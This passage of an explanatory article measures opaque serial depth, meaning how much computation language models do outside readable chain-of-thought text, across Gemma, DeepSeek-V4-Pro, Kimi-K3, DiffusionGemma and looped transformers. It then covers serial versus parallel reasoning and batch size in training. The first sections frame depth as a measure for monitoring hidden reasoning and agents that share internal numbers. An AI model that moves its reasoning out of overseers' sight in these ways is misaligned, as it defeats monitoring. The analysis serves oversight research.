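They add that, because of these conditions, training must not run its backward pass through the symbols as if they were adjustable numbers.

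The rules are deliberately lenient about everything else. They count each token as readable even if reinforcement learning has made the chain of thought too garbled for anyone to follow. A developer can therefore work out a model's NLS depth before training it, from the design, the training plan and the way the model will run. For the same reason, NLS depth can't be used to tell whether a particular chain of thought is honest or even legible, and Sheffield and colleagues recommend using it alongside direct tests of monitoring.

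Applied to 1,000 steps of reasoning, the rules give these results:

| What passes from one step to the next | NLS depth, in forward passes |
|---|---|
| Ordinary tokens, legible or garbled | 1 |
| The model's internal numbers | 1,000 |
| New symbols invented for reasoning | 1,000 |
| Weighted mixtures of likely tokens | 1,000 |

Brown-Cohen and colleagues would classify the mixtures differently, because they consider a mixture of tokens still readable when the model's training is unchanged. They cite evidence that only a few lines of reasoning matter in practice. The two groups could therefore give depths for the same system that differ by a factor of a thousand.

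Hidden reasoning can increase even in a model with low NLS depth. Depth limits how many hidden steps the model can take in sequence, but training affects how well it uses them. Without changing the depth, developers can train the model to do in one pass what it used to write out in several steps.

### The NLS formula and Gemma 3 1B

Sheffield and colleagues also allow more powerful gates, which can compute any function that turns two 32-bit values into one. A circuit may have up to 10^26 gates, and the weights are constants built into them. With these gates, the small network's depth falls from 9 to 1, because it has only one input and one output, and a single gate can compute everything in between. In a large language model, every result depends on thousands of numbers, so adding them up still takes many steps.

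For a standard transformer with L layers, a width of d and a text of S tokens, they give the approximation

NLS depth ≈ L(4⌈log₂ d⌉ + ⌈log₂ S⌉ + 17)

where the brackets ⌈ ⌉ mean rounding up. Nearly all of it comes from sums. Each layer has three sums over the model's width and one over the inner width of the small network, which is typically four times as large. Attention adds one sum over the text and another over about 128 numbers. The 17 covers the last of these, the larger inner width and various single operations.

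A model with 80 layers and a width of 10,000 would have an NLS depth of about 6,600 on a text of 1,000 tokens and about 7,400, only 12 per cent more, on a text of a million tokens.

Sheffield and colleagues worked through Gemma 3 1B in detail. The sums in a local layer look like this:

| Step in a local layer | Depth |
|---|---|
| Preparing the numbers for attention (sum over 1,152) | 10 |
| Comparing tokens (sum over 256) | 9 |
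| Rescaling and exponential | 2 |
| Combining earlier tokens (sum over 512) | 10 |
| Dividing by the total weight | 1 |
| Output of attention (sum over 1,024) | 10 |
| Normalising and adding to the running result | 3 |
| Small network, including its normalisation | 28 |
| Total | 73 |

Some sums take one step fewer than the logarithm suggests. The model's internal numbers have 16 bits, so two fit into each 32-bit value and the first gate can combine four of them at once. A global layer sums over 32,768 tokens instead of 512, which adds 6 and gives 79. Turning the result into a token, including the search for the highest score among 262,144 possible tokens, adds 32:

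22 × 73 + 4 × 79 + 32 = 1,954

The general formula gives 1,976, although Gemma's design differs from the standard one in several respects.

By the earlier convention, the same model had a depth of 4,490. Both figures are upper bounds. Part of the difference comes from the more powerful gates, each of which can now do several operations in a row. Another part comes from arranging the work better. Brown-Cohen and colleagues placed all five normalisations in full on the longest path through each layer, whereas Sheffield and colleagues do most of that work in parallel with the matrix multiplications. The earlier definition also allowed this, so 4,490 is probably well above the minimum depth under that definition.

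A depth figure is therefore of little use without the convention used to count it, but ratios between models vary less with the convention. Gemma 3 27B is 2.6 times as deep as Gemma 3 1B whether depth is calculated by hand or by program, even though the program's figures are much higher. Sheffield and colleagues recommend that developers who keep their designs secret report depth as a multiple of a public model's, calculated in the same way for both. OpenAI gave a looser comparison when it said Astra's depth was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Redwood Research has proposed opaque serial depth as a baseline measure for companies' published policies on monitoring.

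Among open models, NLS depth has grown slowly, at roughly the fourth root of the number of active parameters. Training compute has grown about fivefold a year, and efficient training increases parameters with the square root of compute. From these trends, Sheffield and colleagues calculate that depth would grow by about 22 per cent a year, doubling every three to four years. They found no open model with an ordinary chain of thought that had a depth above 17,000. If models start to reason in their internal numbers instead of text, one design change could raise depth by more than decades of growth at that rate.

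### DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi-K3

Cheap operations can make up much of a model's measured depth. Each of the 61 layers in DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open Chinese model, repeatedly rescales a small table of 16 numbers until its rows and columns have the right totals. The layer does this twice, and each time adds about 100 to the depth:

61 × 2 × 100 = 12,200

The rescaling uses no learned parameters and could hardly contain any hidden reasoning. Sheffield and colleagues consider the model's high depth a flaw in their definition.

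Their figures suggest, however, that the rescaling is only part of the explanation. Without it, the longest remaining path is 25 per cent shorter. The model's total is at most 17,000 operations, so the fall is at most about 4,000, well short of 12,200, presumably because another long path then becomes the longest. At least 9,000 operations would remain, whereas the formula for standard transformers gives about 5,700 for a model with 61 layers, a width of 10,000 and a text of a million tokens.

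Gates that accept larger values would be one fix. A gate with two 256-bit inputs could take all 16 numbers at once and do the whole rescaling in one step. But it could also replace small trained parts of a network, as the 32-bit gate replaced the network of depth 9, so Sheffield and colleagues would have to treat the weights as inputs instead of constants. The fix would still fail for a larger table, and they suggest that companies could justify leaving out such operations case by case.

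Kimi-K3's depth is harder to measure because some of its layers replace ordinary attention with a running summary, which the software usually updates one token at a time. Updating the summary this way creates an unreadable path as long as the text. But a mathematically equivalent method calculates the summary in parallel, and circuit depth can be measured along that shorter path. Kimi-K3's NLS depth is therefore higher than that of a standard transformer of its size, but not enormously so. Older recurrent networks generally have no such parallel method, so their depth grows in proportion to the length of the text.

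Sheffield and colleagues think the increase in Kimi-K3 is a concern for monitoring, though probably a smaller one than the same increase from extra layers. The NLS figure doesn't distinguish between the two kinds of increase.

### DiffusionGemma

DiffusionGemma, a Google model based on the 26-billion-parameter Gemma 4, writes 256 tokens at a time. It starts with random tokens and revises the whole block in up to 48 passes, though it usually stops after 12 to 16. From each pass to the next it carries the current tokens and, for every position, a set of numbers that blends the tokens it considers likely. Engels and colleagues calculated its depth on a text of 256,000 tokens with and without the assumption that people can read what passes between the steps:

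| Model | Opaque serial depth | Relative to Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 26B A4B | 21,235 | 1 |
| DiffusionGemma, readable between passes | 23,571 | 1.1 |
| DiffusionGemma, unreadable, 48 passes | 608,016 | 28.6 |

The highest figure is the worst case. At the usual 12 to 16 passes, the last ratio would be about 7 to 10.

To test which assumption was closer to the truth, Engels and colleagues restricted each blend to a few tokens. The model scored as well as before on tests of coding, mathematics and science when they kept only the eight most likely tokens at each position, or only those with a probability above 3 per cent. They then examined the blends on 800 prompts from real users. Most of the tokens above the 3 per cent threshold were predictions of the final text, meaning that they matched or resembled the token that ended up in that position or a nearby one. The eight most likely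 tokens were harder to interpret, because the model often gave the first almost all of the probability and the other seven were fairly arbitrary.

This is good evidence that the current model does little hidden reasoning between passes. It is weaker evidence that the design is limited to 1.1, because the released model still carries the full blends, and heavier training could teach it to use them for something else. Engels and colleagues give a similar warning about future models. DiffusionGemma counts as deep under the NLS rules because a blend isn't one of the tokens the model learned from text.

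DiffusionGemma also shows why opaque serial depth and the serial compute of an answer need separate figures. Gemma 4 needs 256 passes to write a block of 256 tokens, while DiffusionGemma usually needs 12 to 16. Given the depths in the table, DiffusionGemma's critical path for the block is about 14 to 19 times shorter than Gemma 4's, even though its longest unreadable path may be several times longer.

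### Maximum opaque FLOP

Depth counts a step that changes 16 numbers the same as one that multiplies huge matrices. It also doesn't measure how many models are running in parallel. Suppose 100 agents each reason for 1,000 steps and exchange their internal numbers after every step. The longest unreadable path is only slightly longer than for one agent working alone, but the group performs 100 times as much unreadable computation.

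Sheffield and colleagues therefore also propose measuring the maximum FLOP of any opaque system, meaning one or more models that interact without readable tokens between them. The 100 agents in the example form a single opaque system. If they reasoned and communicated in ordinary text, each forward pass would be a separate system, and the maximum would be the FLOP of the largest pass.

Opaque FLOP can't replace depth as a measure. An ordinary model that reads a very long prompt in one pass may perform about as much opaque computation as a model that reasons at length in its internal numbers, although the ordinary model's longest path is far shorter. Opaque FLOP also rises whenever developers build a bigger model. Sheffield and colleagues expect it to be useful mainly for detecting very large jumps, such as a change from agents that write to one another to agents that share internal numbers.

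### Looped transformers

A looped transformer runs some of its layers several times before it produces a token. Looping increases FLOP and depth without adding parameters, whereas adding layers to a conventional transformer increases all three.

*Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (Geiping, McLeish and colleagues, 2025) describes a looped model with 3.5 billion parameters. A few layers prepare the input, a central block runs repeatedly, and a few more layers produce the output. Each loop receives both the prepared input and the result of the previous loop. Running the block 32 times gives the model 132 layers in sequence. At its highest settings, the model uses as much compute as a conventional model with 50 billion parameters.

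More loops improved the model's answers, but with diminishing returns. Over four increasing loop counts, its score on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, rose from 49 to 65, then 69.5 and finally 69.9 per cent. *LoopCoder-v2* (2026) notes that every extra loop is another full pass through the shared block, and that standard software stores a separate cache for each loop. Waiting time and cache memory therefore grow with the number of loops, while the parameter count stays the same.

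To measure what a repeated layer is worth, Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis (2026), in *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?*, trained models that all ran 20 layers in sequence. The first two and last two layers ran once. The 16 in between were either all different or consisted of a smaller block that ran two, four or eight times. One set of models with the same width had these properties, excluding the parameters for the vocabulary:

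| Times the block runs | Layers in sequence | Parameters (millions) | Relative FLOP per token | Equivalent parameters (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 98 | 1.00 | 98 |
| 2 | 20 | 60 | 1.02 | 75 |
| 4 | 20 | 40 | 1.03 | 58 |
| 8 | 20 | 30 | 1.07 | 47 |

The last column follows from their scaling law, a formula that predicts a model's error on unseen text from its size and training data:

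error = E + A(N₁ + r^φ N₂)^−α + B D^−β

N₁ is the number of parameters in the layers that run once, N₂ is the number in the repeated block, r is the number of times the block runs, and D is the number of training tokens. The other letters are constants that Schwethelm and colleagues estimated from their results. If φ were 1, repeating the block would be as good as adding new blocks with the same number of layers, and if φ were 0, repeating it would not help at all.

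The estimate of φ across 116 training runs is 0.46, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 0.41 to 0.53. Running one block four times is then equivalent to having 4^0.46, or about 1.9, different blocks, and running it eight times is equivalent to having about 2.6. In the paper's example, a looped model with 410 million parameters and four loops predicts text about as well as a conventional model with 580 million, but takes as much compute to train as one with a billion.

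The exponent φ depends on how developers build and train the model. Backpropagating through only the later loops cut training compute per token by about 30 per cent, but lowered φ to 0.38. Giving the model two parallel channels for passing results between loops raised φ to 0.65. Schwethelm and colleagues didn't add such channels to the conventional model, which might also have benefited from them.

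The runs were small, and the law describes how well models predict text in general. Conventional models were clearly better at recalling facts, which requires parameters. On reading comprehension, models with two or four loops did about as well as the conventional one. The models were too small to give a clear result on reasoning, where earlier researchers had reported the greatest benefits from looping. An exponent of 0.46 therefore doesn't mean that a repeated layer supports only half as much serial reasoning as a new one.

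All four designs in the table have nearly the same depth, because depth counts a repeated layer each time it runs. When developers instead add loops to a fixed set of layers, depth rises in proportion. Running an entire model twice doubles its depth. On Sheffield and colleagues' trend for conventional models, the same increase would take three to four years.

A developer may also be able to change the number of loops after training, so a looped model can have several depths. Sheffield and colleagues consider the largest depth used in practice the most important to track. Adding loops eventually stops helping. Schwethelm and colleagues cite one study in which gains levelled off near the average number of loops used in training, and another in which a model trained with up to four loops gained nothing from more than four.

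Even a fixed number of loops may not limit depth if the loops share a cache. Geiping and colleagues describe an option in which later loops overwrite the stored results of earlier ones to save memory. The first loop for a new token can then read a result from a late loop for the previous token. If it reads from the fifth loop each time, 1,000 tokens can form an unreadable chain of about 4,000 loops, even if no token goes through more than five.

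## What long chains can do that parallel work cannot

Systems A and B in the earlier comparison wrote the same number of tokens, but A took longer. On some problems, A would also find an answer that B could not. One example is a puzzle made of two long strings of numbered dots. The model gets a shuffled list of neighbouring pairs and must work out which of two end dots is on the same string as a given starting dot. If the model can look up one dot per token, A's chain of 64,000 tokens can follow a string of about 64,000 links to its end. Each of B's 64 chains has to stop after 1,000 dots, and adding more chains doesn't let any of them go further.

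Complexity theory has precise versions of this difference, although some of the best-known claims about it are still conjectures.

### P, NC and TC0

A problem belongs to the class P if an ordinary computer can solve it in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's size n, such as n² or n³. This limits total compute but not the critical path. The class NC limits both, because it contains only problems that circuits can solve with a polynomial number of gates and a depth that grows no faster than some fixed power of log n. When n is a million, (log₂ n)² is about 400. Adding up n numbers belongs to NC because repeatedly adding them in pairs takes a depth of about log₂ n.

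In TC0, circuit depth must stay the same however large the input is. To allow this, each gate may take any number of inputs, and there are majority gates, which output 1 if more than half of their inputs are 1. The previous section measured depth using gates with two inputs, so summing over a longer text added a little depth, whereas in TC0 it adds none.

Every problem in TC0 is also in NC, and every problem in NC is also in P. Most researchers believe the three classes differ. The P-complete problems are the main candidates for being in P but outside NC. Any problem in P can be translated into any of these with little computation, so a fast parallel method for one of them would give one for everything in P. The standard example is the circuit value problem, which is to find the output of a circuit given its logic gates, their connections and their inputs. The obvious method works through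 the gates in order, and nobody knows how to skip most of the steps.

### Why written steps help a transformer

A transformer with a fixed number of layers and limited numerical precision can solve only problems in TC0 in a single forward pass. Liu and colleagues cite proofs of this by Merrill and Sabharwal and by Chiang. A longer prompt gives each layer more numbers to combine, but it doesn't add layers.

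Imagine five cups that someone shuffles n times, with a full description of each shuffle. The task is to say where every cup ends up. The best parallel method known combines the shuffles in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, and so on, which takes 10 rounds for 1,000 shuffles. A model with a fixed number of layers eventually runs out of rounds as n grows. It could in principle memorise the outcome of every possible sequence, but there are 120^n of them. If the model can write, it only has to note the order of the cups after each shuffle, and each note is easy to work out from the one before. (Liu and colleagues treat this problem as lying outside TC0, which is widely believed but unproved.)

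Merrill and Sabharwal also proved that a transformer can imitate any computer program by writing roughly one token per program step. A chain of polynomial length is therefore enough for every problem in P. The theorem shows that suitable weights exist, but not that training will find them. A chain whose length stays constant as the problem grows can't take the model beyond TC0, because a constant number of TC0 passes is still in TC0.

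| Claim | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| One pass of a fixed-depth, limited-precision transformer stays within TC0 | Theorem |
| A chain of polynomial length is enough for any problem in P | Theorem, given suitable weights |
| Some problems in P lie outside TC0, so written steps add ability | Conjecture |
| Some problems in P lie outside NC | Conjecture |
| Common tasks such as mathematical questions lie outside NC | Hypothesis, also dependent on the conjecture above |

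AI systems settled many old questions about computation in the autumn of 2026, but apparently not whether TC0, NC and P are different classes. The *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) lists 40 groups of results in theoretical computer science up to 7 October, and none of their titles mentions a separation of these classes. In late November, Anthropic and OpenAI released proofs of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP. Lance Fortnow's blog post *VP ≠ VNP* (Computational Complexity, 2026) explains that the proof provides no technique for separating the traditional classes.

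VP ≠ VNP is also about total compute. It shows that calculating the permanent of a matrix takes more than polynomially many additions and multiplications. Fortnow mentions an older theorem, more relevant to serial compute, that every circuit in VP has an equivalent with a depth of about (log n)². So no computation in VP needs a long critical path, whereas most people believe that some problems in P do need one and are therefore outside NC.

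A proof of P ≠ NP wouldn't settle whether P equals NC either, because it would only separate P from a larger class. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, put his confidence in P ≠ NP at 96 per cent. Known lower bounds for general circuits remain modest. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI's AI Quietly Solved a 1970s Maths Problem*, reports the first superlinear bound on Boolean circuits for checking whether all the items in a list are different, and it exceeds n only by a power of log n. Separating P from NC would require a proof that some problem in P has no shallow circuits of polynomial size.

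Wide belief in these conjectures is some evidence for them, but it can be wrong. The exponential time hypothesis, proposed in 1999, concerns how long it takes to solve 3-SAT, a standard logic problem. Researchers had derived many other results from it by the time OpenAI refuted it in October 2026 (*The Exponential Time Refutation*, Computational Complexity, 2026). Liu and colleagues accept that their definition of a serial problem would be invalid if NC equaled P.

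### The Serial Scaling Hypothesis

Liu and colleagues' Serial Scaling Hypothesis is that progress on many important machine learning problems requires more serial computation, not just more parallel computation. One of their examples is a hard Sudoku, in which each blank depends on others. They call a problem inherently serial if it lies outside the complexity class NC, and propose that predicting cellular automata, simulating moving bodies, making sequences of decisions and answering mathematical questions are all inherently serial.

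Cellular automata are the strongest example of work that needs a long chain of steps. In Rule 110, each cell is black or white, and eight fixed rules set its colour in the next row from its current colour and those of its two neighbours. Predicting a cell's colour many rows later is P-complete, so it can't be done quickly in parallel unless every problem solvable in polynomial time can be (P = NC). Predicting physical systems can be just as hard, since colliding billiard balls can act as logic gates. Liu and colleagues construct an artificial decision task in which an agent has to judge which of two circuits carries a signal deeper. Making even approximately optimal choices would solve a P-complete problem, so no fast parallel policy can do it unless P = NC.

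Liu and colleagues' argument about mathematics is weaker. They represent a school word problem as a graph of arithmetic operations and observe that evaluating such graphs is P-complete in general. But that result concerns how the computation scales as the graphs grow, so it has little bearing on a school problem with only a few operations. By the theorem Fortnow mentions, many larger calculations may also have shallow equivalents if they don't multiply too many quantities together. Finding the right approach to a competition problem may well take many dependent steps, but they don't prove that it does.

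Whether a problem is in NC is also only a rough guide to waiting time. With a million inputs, a method of depth (log₂ n)³ takes about 8,000 sequential steps, while one of depth √n takes 1,000. A problem whose best method had depth √n would count as inherently serial, even though it would finish sooner at this size. Liu and colleagues note that their claims apply to the hardest cases of a problem. Most cases in practice may be easier, and an approximate answer may be good enough.

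### The argument about diffusion models

Diffusion models such as DiffusionGemma turn noise into an answer over many consecutive passes, but these passes do not always add serial compute the way a chain of thought does. Liu and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the passes add only a constant amount.

The proof starts from an existing bound on how far the model's answers are from the ideal distribution:

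error ≤ c × [(d/T)(log T)³ + ε√(log T)]

T is the number of passes, d is the dimension of the set of possible answers, ε measures how far the network's corrections are from the ideal ones, and c is a constant. More passes shrink the first term. If d stays fixed and ε is small enough, some fixed T brings the error below one half for problems of every size. A fixed number of TC0 passes is still in TC0, so the whole procedure is too. A majority vote over enough copies, each starting from different noise, is almost always right. A counting argument then removes the randomness by showing that some fixed choice of noise makes the vote right for every input of a given length. Finding that choice might take exponential time.

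The theorem applies only when the answer's dimension doesn't grow with the size of the problem. A model that writes out more working for larger problems breaks this condition. DiffusionGemma writes blocks of tokens one after another, so it can carry a chain of thought from block to block, and the theorem doesn't rule out this kind of serial reasoning.

The condition on ε is more restrictive than it looks. When a problem has one right answer, the ideal correction at every pass leads straight to that answer. A shallow network whose corrections are nearly ideal can therefore nearly solve the problem in one pass, so further passes add little. The network would presumably fail the condition on a problem too hard for a single pass. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a network used in some other way could in principle carry out any computation over its passes. Their statement that diffusion models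 cannot solve inherently serial problems is broader than what the theorem proves.

They also cite practical evidence that extra passes soon stop helping. One language model predicted text about as well with 32 passes as with 1,024. But ordinary text contains few long chains of dependent steps, so predicting it is a weak test of serial ability.

### Short chains on bridge graphs

*Let Me Think!* (Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues, 2025) compares long chains with many short ones on problems like the puzzle with two strings. Each problem has two identical, unconnected graphs, with a starting point in one and a possible target in each. The model has to say which target can be reached from the start, so a random guess is right half the time.

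Their first theorem is that voting cannot make up for chains of constant length. A constant-length chain is in TC0, and a majority vote over polynomially many chains adds only one majority gate, so the whole system is still in TC0. Its accuracy therefore approaches 50 per cent on large graphs. A single chain of polynomial length can solve the problem by searching the graph. The theorem depends on the conjecture that TC0 doesn't contain all the problems a computer can solve with a very small (logarithmic) amount of memory.

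To study longer chains, Mirtaheri and colleagues replaced the conjecture with the simplifying assumption that a chain learns about the graph only by looking up the neighbours of one point at a time. For two strings of L links each, L − 1 lookups are always enough to find the answer, while any method with at most (L − 2)/2 lookups is right exactly half the time. With 1,000 lookups per chain, system B could solve strings of up to 1,001 links. With 2,002 or more links, each chain would be guessing, so voting would not improve accuracy.

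The experiments used "bridge" graphs, which contain a series of junctions. Three paths leave each junction: a short route of three links and a long route of five, which both lead to the next junction, and a dead end of three links. The graph's depth is the number of these stages. The points have random labels, and the model receives the links in random order, so nothing at a junction shows which path to take.

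Mirtaheri and colleagues trained small four-layer transformers on one of three kinds of worked solution. The first gave only the shortest path to the target. The second gave the path a search eventually found, without its wrong turns. The third gave the whole search, including the wrong turns. All the models trained on the same number of tokens for each task. At depth 5, the models trained on whole searches found a valid path every time, compared with 11.2 per cent of the time for the second kind and 0.0 per cent for the first.

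The short-chain models failed because they couldn't see which turn was right before taking it. In Mirtaheri and colleagues' slides for NeurIPS 2025, a machine learning conference, the predicted chance of success comes from random turns alone. Taking the short route each time has a probability of 1/3 at the first junction and 1/4 at each later one, where one of the four unexplored paths leads backwards. Avoiding only the dead ends and backward paths has a probability of 2/3 and then 1/2. The following figures apply these formulas, extend them to depth 10, and assume that a checker can recognise a valid route:

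| Depth | Chance of shortest path | Chains for a 90% chance | Chance of any direct path | Chains for a 90% chance | Points in a full search, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 6 | 67% | 3 | 11 |
| 3 | 2.1% | 110 | 17% | 13 | 31 |
| 5 | 0.13% | 1,768 | 4.2% | 55 | 51 |
| 10 | 0.00013% | 1.8 million | 0.13% | 1,768 | 101 |

The full search grows by about ten points per stage, while the number of short chains doubles or quadruples. At depth 5, each shortest path has 16 points, so 1,768 attempts would write about 28,000 points to do what one search does in 51 or fewer. The first kind of model succeeded as often as the formula predicted, and the second kind did somewhat better because it sometimes recovered from a wrong turn.

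The model could learn from those recoveries. Mirtaheri and colleagues repeatedly sampled solutions to 500,000 problems, kept the valid ones and trained the model on them. After four rounds, with the same number of layers, its success at depth 3 had risen from 21 to 92 per cent and its chains had grown longer.

The gap remains even when a chain is long enough to contain the shortest path. For example, in a graph with 400 stages, each with a short route of three links, a long route of six and no dead ends, the shortest path has 1,200 links. Another of their theorems shows that a suitable search succeeds at least 99.9 per cent of the time with 2,880 lookups, but no search that starts from the given point and follows links can succeed more than 50.001 per cent of the time with 1,440. It would take a majority vote of about a billion of these shorter chains to be right two times in three.

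The assumption about lookups has no direct proof. The small models behaved much as it implies, but larger models might search further ahead in a single pass. Mirtaheri and colleagues found the same general pattern in three models with 32 billion parameters: Qwen3, a version of DeepSeek-R1, and s1. Without written reasoning, these models did little better than chance, even at depth 2, but they did very well with a long chain. Accuracy began to rise only after about a thousand tokens, many of which the models used to describe their approach. That threshold therefore has more to do with how the models write than with the graph, whose shortest path had six links.

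The bridge-graph puzzle is not inherently serial in Liu and colleagues' sense, because connectivity belongs to NC. A parallel method could start with a list of each dot's neighbours, then repeatedly expand every dot's list by adding the lists of the dots already on it. The reach doubles each round, so 16 rounds would cover a string of 64,000 links, but this would take far more total compute. Independent chains can't do this because they never exchange results. A looped transformer could in principle, since Liu and colleagues cite a proof that repeating layers a number of times proportional to log n lets a transformer solve more problems. The bridge-graph study shows a weakness of separate short attempts, which parallel methods that combine their results along the way may not share.

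### Long chains and voting at equal token counts

In the experiments on the small model trained on whole searches, a longer chain always beat more chains with the same total number of tokens. This comparison is somewhat unfair to parallel sampling, because a search cut off early usually leaves nothing useful. The models trained on short paths are a fairer test, and they did badly too.

Tests on ordinary questions provide similar evidence. Aggarwal and Welleck, whose results Liu and colleagues reproduce, controlled how long a model reasoned and compared longer chains with majority voting at the same token budget. Longer chains had the higher average score over four sets of mathematics problems, from school competitions to olympiads. Muennighoff and colleagues, in their work on s1, found that accuracy on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, kept rising with longer reasoning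 until the text reached the model's maximum length, while voting levelled off.

Comparing methods at equal token counts slightly favours the long chain, which uses more attention compute per token, as A did. This difference is far too small to matter on bridge graphs, where the long chain's advantage grows exponentially, but it could matter when two methods are a few points apart on a mathematics test.

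Depth within a single network can have a similar advantage over width. Liu and colleagues cite an experiment on controlling a simulated humanoid in which a network with eight layers of width 256 did better than one with four layers of width 4,096. The wider network had roughly a hundred times as many parameters, so it used far more total compute for each decision.

### When parallel attempts do as well

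Repeated sampling is much stronger when a reliable checker can pick out a correct answer. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^n. With p at 5 per cent, 64 attempts give a 96 per cent chance. Voting without a checker could lower accuracy, since a mistake that appears in 30 per cent of the attempts would outvote the correct answer. Repeated sampling is well suited to proofs that a computer can verify and programs with thorough tests. On bridge graphs, too, checking the routes worked better than voting on the answers.

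A checker helps only if p, the chance that one attempt succeeds, isn't tiny. On bridge graphs, p for very short chains shrinks exponentially as the problem grows, so even a perfect checker can't make them work. But when a model succeeds one time in twenty because it has to find the right idea, sampling many short attempts may be the best use of a fixed amount of compute.

Extra length can also bring no benefit. In Mirtaheri and colleagues' experiments, models trained on short paths stopped improving when allowed to write more, because they had never learned how to continue after a wrong turn. For the larger models, they conclude that parallel sampling becomes a better use of compute once chains are long enough, since further length brings diminishing returns. Zheng and colleagues found that the winning answer in a vote usually took the lead less than a third of the way through the longest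 chain, which suggests that many long chains already pass this point.

Some problems require an enormous amount of work, but very little of it must happen in order. A crude solver for 3-SAT can try all 2^n possible assignments of n variables at once, and a shallow circuit can check each one. Better algorithms are known that reduce the total work, but in the worst case it still grows faster than any polynomial. Liu and colleagues accept that total cost is the main obstacle for problems of this kind.

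Other tasks divide into parts whose results are easy to merge. *Graph of Thoughts* (2023) describes prompting a model so that one "thought", or unit of written reasoning, splits into several, and later thoughts combine their results. It compares methods by latency, the number of thoughts in sequence, and by volume, the number of earlier thoughts that could have influenced the last one. A single chain of 1,534 thoughts has high volume but a latency of about 1,534. Dividing the same total among independent chains reduces both. A tree that splits in two until it has 512 branches, then merges them in pairs, also contains 1,534 thoughts. Its longest path has only 19 thoughts, but every earlier thought in the tree can influence the last one.

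This works for sorting a long list or combining notes on many documents. But volume doesn't measure how many dependent steps a method can take. A tree with 19 thoughts in sequence can't follow a procedure that needs 1,000 sequential steps. *ThreadWeaver* shortened the longest path slightly with almost no change in accuracy, which suggests that some of the work in competition mathematics can run in parallel but a long part of it can't.

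### When total compute is a poor guide to ability

Total compute predicts ability badly when a task needs many dependent steps, the system has no short parallel method for it, and a wrong guess along the way is hard to repair. Likely examples are following a long computer program, keeping track of objects through many changes, and simulating interacting bodies. Total compute predicts ability better for searches where a good checker can test each attempt, and for work that splits into independent parts, provided that each attempt or part is long enough to be useful.

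On tasks of the first kind, accuracy can stay flat as total compute rises, then jump once the chains are long enough. In the puzzle with strings of 10,000 links, doubling the number of B's chains from 64 to 128 would double its compute, but its answer would still be a guess. A single chain of 10,000 tokens would solve the puzzle with less than a sixth of the tokens B uses now.

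## Serial steps and total compute in training

Training is also a chain of steps. The software runs the model on a batch of text, works out how each parameter should change to predict that text better (the gradient), changes the parameters, and repeats the process with a new batch. These updates must run in order, because each gradient depends on the parameters that the previous update produced. Within one update, the model can process the whole batch in parallel, so training on the same text takes fewer updates when the batches are larger.

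The earlier example of 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10^24 FLOP. Suppose each chip sustains 3 × 10^14 FLOP/s:

| Batch size | Updates | Chips | Time per update | Length of run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 million tokens | 2.5 million | 10,000 | 0.8 seconds | 23 days |
| 16 million tokens | 625,000 | 40,000 | 0.8 seconds | 6 days |

Both runs use the same number of FLOPs and the same amount of chip time. The larger batch provides enough work per update for 40,000 chips. On only 10,000 chips, each larger-batch update would take 3.2 seconds and the run would still last 23 days. The comparison assumes the two models turn out equally good, which is true only up to a certain batch size.

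### The trade-off between updates and examples

The gradient from one batch is an estimate of the gradient over all the text the model could train on. Averaging over B examples divides the variance of this estimate by B. When the batch is small the estimate is mostly noise, and doubling the batch lets each update make nearly twice as much progress. When the batch is very large the estimate is almost exact, and doubling it hardly helps. McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, derived a formula for this:

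progress per update = greatest possible progress / (1 + B_noise/B)

B_noise is the "noise scale", which measures how much the gradients of single examples vary compared with the size of the average gradient. If the same relation holds over a whole run, the number of updates S needed to reach a given level of performance is

S = S_min(1 + B_crit/B)

where S_min is the number needed with an unlimited batch and B_crit is an average noise scale for the run. The number of examples, E, is B times S, which gives

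E = E_min(1 + B/B_crit)

where E_min = B_crit × S_min is the least data that could reach the same level. Combining the two equations removes B:

(S/S_min − 1)(E/E_min − 1) = 1

A run with twice the minimum number of updates therefore needs twice the minimum data, because both factors equal 1. A run with 10 per cent more updates than the minimum needs 11 times the minimum data, because the first factor is 0.1 and the second must be 10. For a given model, it also needs 11 times the minimum FLOP.

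The critical batch size, B_crit, is E_min/S_min, where E_min is the smallest number of training examples and S_min the smallest number of updates that can reach a given loss. A run at this batch size uses twice both minimums. A batch ten times larger cuts the number of updates by 45 per cent but multiplies the total FLOP by 5.5.

The equation for S can also be written as E_min/B + S_min, which has the same form as the limit W/p + D for a computation on p processors. The minimum data, E_min, corresponds to total compute, W; the minimum number of updates, S_min, corresponds to the critical path, D; and the batch size, B, corresponds to the number of processors, p. Beyond the critical batch size, most of the extra examples are redundant.

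McCandlish and colleagues tested the theory on eight tasks, including image recognition, Atari games and the computer game Dota 2. The noise scale predicted the largest useful batch to within about a factor of ten. The derivation assumes plain gradient descent, but developers usually train language models with Adam, which adjusts the step size separately for each parameter.

### Critical batch size in language models

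Later measurements suggest that the critical batch size depends mainly on how much text a model trains on and hardly at all on the model's size. In *How Does Critical Batch Size Scale in Pre-training?*, Zhang, Morwani and colleagues (2024) trained models of 85 million to 1.2 billion parameters on the same 3 billion tokens and found that the critical batch size barely changed with model size. When they trained a 302-million-parameter model on more text, the critical batch size rose roughly as the number of tokens to the power 0.47. Bergsma, Dey and colleagues (2025), in *Power Lines*, found an exponent of about 0.5 with a different training method.

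The two groups' critical batch sizes are not directly comparable. Zhang and colleagues define theirs as the size at which a run needs 20 per cent more data than it would at the most efficient batch size, while Bergsma and colleagues use the 2018 definition, at which it needs 100 per cent more. By the 2018 formula, the first batch size is about a fifth of the second.

If the critical batch size grows with the square root of the number of training tokens, a run with 100 times as many tokens can use batches 10 times as large, so it needs 10 times as many updates instead of 100 times as many. If the model were also 100 times as large, training would take 10,000 times as many FLOP but still only 10 times as many sequential updates.

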